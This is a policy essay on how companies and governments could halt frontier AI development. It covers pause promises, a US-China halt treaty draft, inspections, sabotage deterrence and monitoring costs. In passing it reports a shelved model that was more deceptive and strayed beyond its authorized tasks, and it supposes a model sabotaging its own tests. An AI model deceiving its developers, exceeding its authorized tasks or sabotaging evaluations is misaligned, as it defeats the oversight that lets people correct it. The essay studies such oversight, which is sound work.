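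In August Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, since published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency alone range from 2.5-fold to 20-fold. A promise that depends on such a number therefore leaves the decision to whoever interprets it.

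Anthropic based its November finding on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic redacted. The company has revised this threshold three times in 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

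Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to a pause. At this point it plans to log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports with outside review. It includes security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

### Two companies that held back

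On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Giving up the launch was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so development had evidently continued.

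Anthropic paused at an earlier stage, delaying its next model's main training run (pretraining) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei said it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

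Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. They could both be right, because Amodei is talking about Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland about when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they will presumably have better methods when the run begins and recover most of the lost time.

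A short wait after training each new model might cause more delay than postponing one training run, because the effects of repeated waits add up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks, though the distributions are very wide.

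### Evaluators inside the company

The delay followed a broader plan that Amodei had published in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
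3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and they had begun work by November.

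In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it has no threshold or test, so nobody outside the company could tell when it applied.

The November essay also proposes that Congress make much of the plan law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training or internally using a new frontier model, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland expects that to delay the two kinds of automation by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

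Most importantly for an off switch, the government could block training and internal use as well as release. In June, Amodei had proposed blocking only releases. He heads a company with one of the best-known voluntary frameworks, and he now wants the state to have the power to stop a training run. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that company promises can replace that power.

President Trump has preferred promises from companies, and on September 29 he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees all of it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly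 to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. None of the four layers commits a company to stop, but the accord endorses outside checks at companies that had not promised them before.

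### What a promise cannot reach

A promise binds only the company that makes it, and only until the company changes its mind. The accord has no Chinese signatories, and the developers it is most important to halt are those who would refuse to sign anything. Whether slowing American companies alone would be enough is disputed. Even a willing company may hesitate to go first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not pace development unless the industry did, apart from admitting evaluators. The November delay went somewhat beyond that.

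Whether a company has paused training is easier to check from inside the company than from outside. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the six weeks on post-training. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by looking at the training schedule. They can report what they find, but they have no power to stop a run.

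A company that breaks a promise to stop mostly risks its reputation. California is a partial exception, because its law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so the state may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so a false claim about a delay might expose it to investor lawsuits, though openly abandoning the delay probably would not.

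A company can pause alone without breaking competition law, but a joint pause is riskier. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors to restrict output, and an agreement not to train better models looks a lot like that. Good intentions may not be a defense, since in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public. Alaga and Schuett called antitrust a particular obstacle to coordinated pausing, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination need government support.

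Congress could exempt a joint pause from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. In 2020, officials used it to let rival firms coordinate medical supplies. Lawyers would have to stretch the act to cover a pause in AI training, and the companies would then need the government's approval before they could stop together.

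A company's pause does not switch off any chips, either. During a six-week delay, a cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP of other work, including experiments for the next model. If the pause lasted longer, a company that rents its chips might give some up, and a rival could rent them. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a company in its position would be under heavy pressure to start using the chips again.

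Amodei seems to accept that company promises leave this problem to governments. In his November essay, he calls for three bills, including the Chip Security Act, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### The case for promises anyway

A company can act on evidence that nobody else has. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own test results, and it needed no inspectors, treaty or statute to do so. A government that learned of the same results a month later would still have had to find a legal basis for an order.

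States can also reuse what company promises produce. Williams and Freund note that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for the California and New York laws. The frameworks' thresholds and tests could also serve as a foundation for a standby authority, which needs a trigger that engineers can measure. Embedded evaluators would learn how a frontier laboratory works, and governments are short of people with that knowledge.

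How much time a promise gains depends on what the company stops. A postponed training run that gains 2 or 3 days barely helps a legislature that needs six months to pass a law. Also stopping research on more capable models would gain much more time, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did that in 2026. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is useful partly as practice, and the same is true of longer stops. Engineers who have postponed a large run know which contracts, customers and other jobs depended on it, and officials would need that information before ordering every laboratory to stop at once.

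## Getting other countries to stop and checking that they have

A halt in one country, whether its companies or its legislature impose it, leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

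### What a country gains by stopping alone

A Chinese company could catch up with American companies during an American pause without overtaking them. Six months in, it might match the best American model while the dangerous system was still years away. *America First*, a blog post on whether the United States could slow down alone, points out that the case for global coordination depends on the assumption that China would otherwise pull ahead. A follower can read the leader's papers and train on its models' answers, but once the leader stops, there is nothing new to copy, so the follower might slow down after catching up.

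A shortage of chips would probably not stop it, though. If Chinese companies still own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, they have roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. A tenth of those could perform 10^27 FLOP, the guess used earlier for a dangerous system, in about six months.

Stopping without other countries helps most when the danger comes from the leading country's own laboratories. If an American company found that its unfinished model was sabotaging its tests, halting that project would remove the nearest threat even if China continued its own work.

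Dario Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much domestic measures can achieve. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that the right choices at home could make the risk "very small", though Amodei does not say so outright. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. It would have the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

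The main question is how long it takes to learn to build such systems safely. The American lead and some chip controls might provide almost enough time if the answer is a year or two, but not if it is ten. Nobody can answer this today, which is a reason to want a switch that could work internationally. Pausing first, as in Lifland's plan, also has a drawback, since a six-month lead could run out long before the negotiations finish.

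Building an off switch uses up much less of a country's lead in AI than using it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. That seems plausible for reporting and testing rules, but the argument doesn't apply to a halt.

### A full pause regime on paper

Under MIRI's draft agreement for a joint halt, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and the halt could last for decades.

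Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. For further training of existing models, the limit would be 10^23 FLOP.

Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and move them if necessary. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have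 to switch those chips off.

The 120 days look optimistic for small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They also describe a staged version, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000. That would match what inspectors can do, but would give governments more time to hide the smaller sites.

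The research limits cover better AI chips, methods for training AI on scattered chips, and work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Applied work such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which is a manageable number to follow.

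A government suspected of a violation would first be asked about it, and would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to explain. After that, the coalition could demand more monitoring, make the government give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The last resort is what the draft calls Protective Actions: sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware. A state that took such action would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

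Countries outside the coalition could face the same measures. They would also have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them, because members would normally refuse to sell them. Scher and colleagues see access to permitted AI infrastructure as the natural reward for joining.

### Who could block an inspection

The draft has a serious weakness in how it checks the two leading countries. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Routine monitoring of declared sites would not need this approval, so the veto matters most for hidden chips.

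The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model, has the opposite rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without the other's approval. Either rule would be an improvement.

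Without such a change, a country that suspected a secret site in the other would have to rely on its own spies and on Protective Actions. The draft lets a single state take such actions on its own evidence, and the council reviews them only afterwards.

### Clauses that could wait in the drawer

The draft agreement has no provision for keeping its restrictions dormant. Its 120-day period starts when the agreement enters into force, and the limits on training apply at once. But governments could separate the preparations from the restrictions, and the table shows one way to do it.

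| Part of the draft | Could be agreed or started before a halt | Has force only during a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Advance notice of very large runs, a body that can set the ceiling | The ceiling, permission for smaller runs |
| Chip register | Declarations, notice of transfers | Moving small clusters to monitored sites |
| Chip production | Tracking new chips | Caps on output |
| Workload checks | Joint tests at a few sites | Continuous monitoring, switching off chips that inspectors cannot check |
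| Research limits | Definitions | Bans, interviews, auditors |
| Inspections on demand | Procedures, lists of inspectors, practice visits | Entry to suspected secret sites |
| Penalties | A channel for questions and complaints | Sanctions, sabotage, force |

The staged plan that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft already includes much of the middle column. In its second stage, the two countries would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly lists of data centers. They would not negotiate the limits until the third stage.

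A dormant agreement also needs a procedure for activating it. If both governments have to consent at the time, either can block it, and years of preparation might achieve nothing. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran solved a similar problem with a "snapback" clause. Any one of the main participants could bring back United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections.

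An AI agreement could similarly let either country activate the limits for both. But the country that was behind would be tempted to activate them just to hold back its rival, and the country ahead would expect this and refuse to sign. Tying activation to something both sides could measure, such as an agreed test result, would help, though they would probably argue about the test.

### How long arms control took

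Past arms control agreements suggest how early the diplomacy would have to start. The table shows the time from the first formal round of the talks that produced each agreement to the first inspection under it. For Iran, where inspectors were already present, the end point is the start of monitoring under the new terms.

| Agreement | Talks began | Inspections began | Months | Monitoring it could build on |
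|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | July 1988 | 79 | Mostly satellites |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2011 | 23 | 15 years of inspections under the first START treaty |
| Iran, interim deal | October 2013 | January 2014 | 3 | International inspectors already at declared nuclear sites |
| Iran, final deal | October 2013 | January 2016 | 27 | The same inspectors, with daily access to enrichment plants |

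The INF process took more than five years, even without counting a Soviet walkout of about 16 months. Politics took up most of that time. Once the treaty was in force, American inspectors visited more than 100 Soviet sites in about two months. New START took 11 months to negotiate and another 10 to ratify. The Iran deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, so it did not need the US Senate's approval, but this also made it easy for President Trump to abandon in 2018.

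The three-month figure for Iran leaves out an earlier secret phase of talks, so it slightly understates how long the deal took. Still, the interim deal shows how much time governments save when inspectors already know the buildings and the people who run them. The United States and China have no comparable inspection experience with AI, so on monitoring, AI resembles the INF case more than the other two. The 18 months assumed in the earlier worked example now looks optimistic for an agreement with inspections, unless a disaster speeds up the talks or officials have done much of the work beforehand.

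Governments can move faster when they don't need inspectors. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to finish a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They had failed for years to agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty didn't cover those tests. The AI equivalent might be to shut down the largest known training sites in both countries. Satellites could watch the cooling equipment, and the two sides could negotiate the harder inspections while the sites were shut down. Smaller clusters would be left out, as underground tests were, and as algorithms improve, more dangerous work would fit in them.

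Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for a numerical limit. The precedent is discouraging, since the treaty did not enter into force until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could check the limit. In 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. These experiments helped the two governments agree on how to verify the treaty. Neither government had to accept new limits on weapons to take part, so governments could run a similar exercise at a data center well before any halt.

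### Sabotage without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrence plan that needs no treaty. States would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first by hacking and, if necessary, by attacking data centers. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that it already roughly describes the situation, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. It recommends that states spell out the steps of escalation and build data centers away from cities.

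Intelligence agencies and hacking units are attractive for an off switch because they already exist and could act quickly, without waiting for anyone to ratify an agreement. A credible threat to use them might also make a negotiated halt look better to both sides, and MIRI's draft relies on similar threats as a last resort.

But a state has to know when to carry out the sabotage. Under nuclear deterrence, states respond to an attack nobody could miss, whereas a rival might come close to a dangerous AI system through a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. Sabotage that comes too late may destroy the data center but not the model, because someone could already have copied the parameters elsewhere.

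Sabotage also tends to delay projects more than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly American and Israeli, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump was still telling Xi Jinping in November 2026 that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas an attack on a data center in China or the United States would risk a war between nuclear powers over evidence the attacker might have misread.

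The biggest problem for the switch is that threats of sabotage discourage openness, because a register of large clusters is also a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places are easier to disable, but a government that feared an attack would have reason to bury some of its chips and not declare them. Deterrence also offers no way for a country that has stopped to prove it.

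### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, though not about stopping. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Before Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the Center for American Progress argued that AI control needed more time and that the two countries could help create it. The summit produced a more modest agreement to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

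Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models as well as setting up the channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing is a sensible place to start because both sides have something to offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that China's registration and testing rules did not dramatically slow innovation.

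Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The clearest result, which Bessent described afterwards, was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic safety guardrails but did not describe them. If officials held the November round of the dialogue separately, neither government seems to have published any results.

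Neither Trump nor Xi endorsed anything like a halt. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination and for keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry had already said in September that it wanted the UN to be the main channel but was still willing to talk to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

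Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips for China, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington might offer to relax these controls in a deal, because MIRI's draft offers access to chips as a reward for joining. The controls also give China a reason to make more of its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy as it tried to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

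Wider efforts are weaker. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so most of that work would fall to his successor.

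The United States and China have parts of the first two stages of MIRI's plan. Their leaders have an understanding about military uses, and the two countries have agreed on a channel for incidents. They have not agreed to notify each other of large training runs or to exchange lists of data centers, and no inspector from either country has checked an AI data center in the other. Testing monitoring equipment together at one site in each country, as the nuclear scientists did in 1988, might be the quickest way to shorten a future negotiation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. The obvious risk here is that visitors would learn about the host's hardware. Running the test on a purpose-built rack of older chips, with no company's model on it, would reveal very little.

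## What standing monitoring costs firms and users

Testing inspection equipment on a rack of old chips would inconvenience almost nobody, but companies that ran it permanently in working data centers would pay every year for paperwork, inspectors and slower machines, even if no government ever ordered a halt. They and their customers would also face harms that are harder to price, such as the exposure of secrets and the power that monitoring gives to whoever runs it.

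### Forms and customer checks

Reporting costs companies little. When the US Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for large models and clusters in the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that all newly covered companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. It expected at most 15 companies to qualify, or about 333 hours each, which is two months of one employee's time. At $150 an hour, that is $50,000 a year per company and $750,000 for the industry.

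The proposed BIS reporting requirements would have had each company send an email every quarter and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a technology trade group, called this schedule too heavy and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer. Yearly reports would be of little use for an off switch, because a large training run can be over in a month. Even at ten times the official estimate, the whole industry would pay only $7.5 million, which a cluster of 100,000 H100s earns in less than two days at $2 per chip-hour.

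Customer checks by cloud companies affect far more firms. Another Commerce proposal from 2024 would have made American providers verify their foreign customers' identities. The department expected it to affect about 25 core providers directly, but its upper estimate included almost 2,000 resellers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the lawyers Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the checks to those in finance and noted that the definition of covered services included content delivery and domain name services, which have little to do with training AI. Many of the affected firms are small. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the group's members, which include web hosts and domain registrars,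 as small or medium-sized businesses.

Banks show what such checks can cost. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks and found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules in 2018 cost the three smallest about 2 percent of their operating expenses and the three largest under 1 percent. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, estimates that all financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada costs $61 billion a year. If 2,000 cloud resellers each had operating expenses of $5 million and spent 2 percent of that on compliance, the total would be $200 million a year, more than 250 times the estimate for the AI reporting rule. The $5 million is a guess, but the total depends mostly on how many firms the rule covers.

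A narrower check would avoid most of this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers already count chip-hours for billing. Because a customer could split a large job among several providers, the providers would have to share their totals for the biggest customers. Nobody would have to identify a person who rents a small web server.

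### What inspectors would cost per chip

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on nuclear safeguards, or around €115,000 for each of the more than 1,300 facilities and other locations covered. It has about 280 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a budget of about €80 million and around 100 inspectors, and before the pandemic it inspected 241 chemical plants a year. Neither budget includes what the inspected sites spend on hosting inspectors.

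A very large AI data center would justify closer attention than the average nuclear site. Suppose one has 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each, including their share of the servers, or $3 billion in total. A team of ten keeps two inspectors on duty at all times. Four times a year, the team tests a random sample of 300 chips, as in the earlier inspection example.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
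| Keeping the register up to date | 2 staff at $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Inspectors | 10 at $300,000, including travel and overhead | $3,000,000 |
| The owner's escorts and compliance staff | 10 at $250,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Cameras, seals and meters | $5 million, lasting five years | $1,000,000 |
| Taps on outside connections | 0.01 percent of $3 billion, lasting five years | $60,000 |
| Chips out of use during tests | 1,200 chip-hours at $2 | $2,400 |
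| Total | | About $7 million |

That is $70 per chip per year, or 0.2 percent of a chip's price. The salaries and team sizes are guesses, but even if every figure were three times too low, the yearly cost would be under 1 percent of the price. Teams like this at all 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks would cost about $600 million a year.

Monitoring costs more per chip at small sites. The same team at a site with 1,000 chips would cost $7,000 per chip each year, almost a quarter of the chip's price. Occasional visits at the IAEA's average cost would cut that to about $130 per chip. At a site with 16 chips, even occasional visits would cost about $8,000 per chip.

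### Slower and idle machines

An H100 rented around the clock at $2 an hour earns about $17,500 a year. A monitor that slowed it by 1 percent would cost $175 a year, two and a half times as much as all the inspectors and forms in the example.

Some of the more thorough methods might slow chips by more than that. One design puts a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. If one enclosure in a thousand did this by mistake each year, the average loss would be $30 per chip per year, but the owner of each destroyed chip would lose $30,000. Taps on the links inside a data center would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data center's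 price, which adds $12 to $90 per chip per year over five years.

Slow links between groups of chips would hardly affect a company that sells text. They would affect a company that generates images or video more, because one picture can take as much data as the text of a whole book.

False alarms could cost more than any of this equipment. If inspectors mistakenly stopped the example site for a week, its owner would lose about $34 million, nearly five years of inspection costs. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as training. Kimpson's experiment gives a rate for one chip, which is weak evidence for the rate across a whole building. Until somebody measures the rate for a building, inspectors should respond to an alarm by asking questions and looking more closely while the machines keep running.

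### What three designs expose

| Design | What inspectors learn | Customers' data |
|---|---|---|
| A register of chips and sites | Owners, addresses, chip counts, perhaps the largest tenants | None |
| Measurements of power and traffic | When large runs start and stop, how busy the chips are, the size and timing of messages | Indirect clues |
| Inspection of code and data | Models, training methods, prompts and answers | Potentially everything |

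A register of chip owners reveals the least. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers declarations of who owns chips less sensitive than declarations of how they use them, which contain a company's models and algorithms. It acknowledges that an enemy could use a register to choose targets, but notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Companies would still want to hide their expansion plans from competitors. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce would have kept filings confidential, but the law that protects them lets the president disclose them if withholding them would harm the national defense.

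Measurements can reveal more than their designers intend, even when they don't include anyone's words. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic from a chatbot could often infer the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. An inspectorate that recorded the size and timing of every message leaving a data center would have the same clues about millions of people.

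*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only times and hashes for all traffic in and out, as the network taps described earlier do. This protects the contents from the inspector, but the operator has to keep those contents for later checks, and they may include chats that users have asked to have deleted. When a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that users had deleted as evidence in a copyright case, the company objected that this broke its privacy commitments. Inspectors could reduce the problem by choosing their samples within a few days and letting the operator delete the rest.

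Companies fear inspection of code and data most, because a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train fits on a hard drive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets. It notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections hindered Cold War arms control agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access.

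European companies that use American cloud providers already worry about the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand data from those providers wherever they store it. Counting chips would hardly add to that worry, but routinely inspecting prompts would, and some customers would move to a provider in another country.

### Proving only that a company kept a rule

Several techniques would let an inspector test a model without seeing it. In confidential computing, the chip keeps data encrypted except while running a program that both sides have approved. The company supplies its model, the inspector supplies the test, and only the result comes out. If the result is a pass or a fail, each test reveals at most one bit. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 16 trillion bits, so a million tests would leak less than a ten-millionth of it.

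Even a one-bit answer can reveal sensitive information if the question is whether a company uses a particular training method. The company would therefore like to read the questions beforehand, but the inspector has reason to hide them, because a company that knew the test could prepare its model to pass. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the approved program could limit the kinds of questions inspectors can ask, for example by letting tests run a model but not read its parameters.

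Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. It is probably good enough for a regulator and a company that mostly trust each other, but it is not yet good enough for rival governments. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD servers, and showed they could also fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. They needed physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data center has.

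Another option is a small cluster that both sides have secured, where a lot of data can enter but very little can leave. The hardware could be ordinary, but each government would have to be convinced that its rival had not tampered with it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". The same paper describes better prospects for guarantee processors, and estimates that developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists what these processors might prove, including the kinds of data used in training, but they reveal nothing about sites that don't have them. Mathematical proofs such as Anthropic's FlashProve need no trusted hardware, but are still at the research stage for frontier models.

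Ansari concludes that the methods treaties need most are the least mature. For example, counting operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari considers tamper-proof equipment too high a standard and would accept equipment that reliably shows signs of tampering, as the IAEA does with its seals. That seems reasonable for detecting violations, but it wouldn't help recover a stolen model.

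### When the monitor is the weak point

Monitoring equipment can give attackers a way in. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, by activating a wiretapping feature built into Vodafone's exchanges for the police. A tap in an AI data center would sit beside far more valuable data. Designers can lower the risk by using devices that can only receive data, such as a splitter on an optical fiber, and by letting the data center's owner inspect all the equipment before it is installed.

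Hackers can also target the records that monitoring collects. In January 2024 they broke into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans. CISA found no evidence of theft but had to warn the plants that data might have been stolen. The 2024 AI reporting rule would have required each developer to report how it protected its models, and those descriptions would have been at least as useful to a thief. An off switch doesn't require keeping them in a central database, because inspectors could read them at the company.

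The people running the monitoring sometimes abuse it. When United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, US intelligence used the operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. Any government that hosts foreign inspectors will remember this, so a Chinese official could refuse to let American-made sensors into a data center even with nothing to hide.

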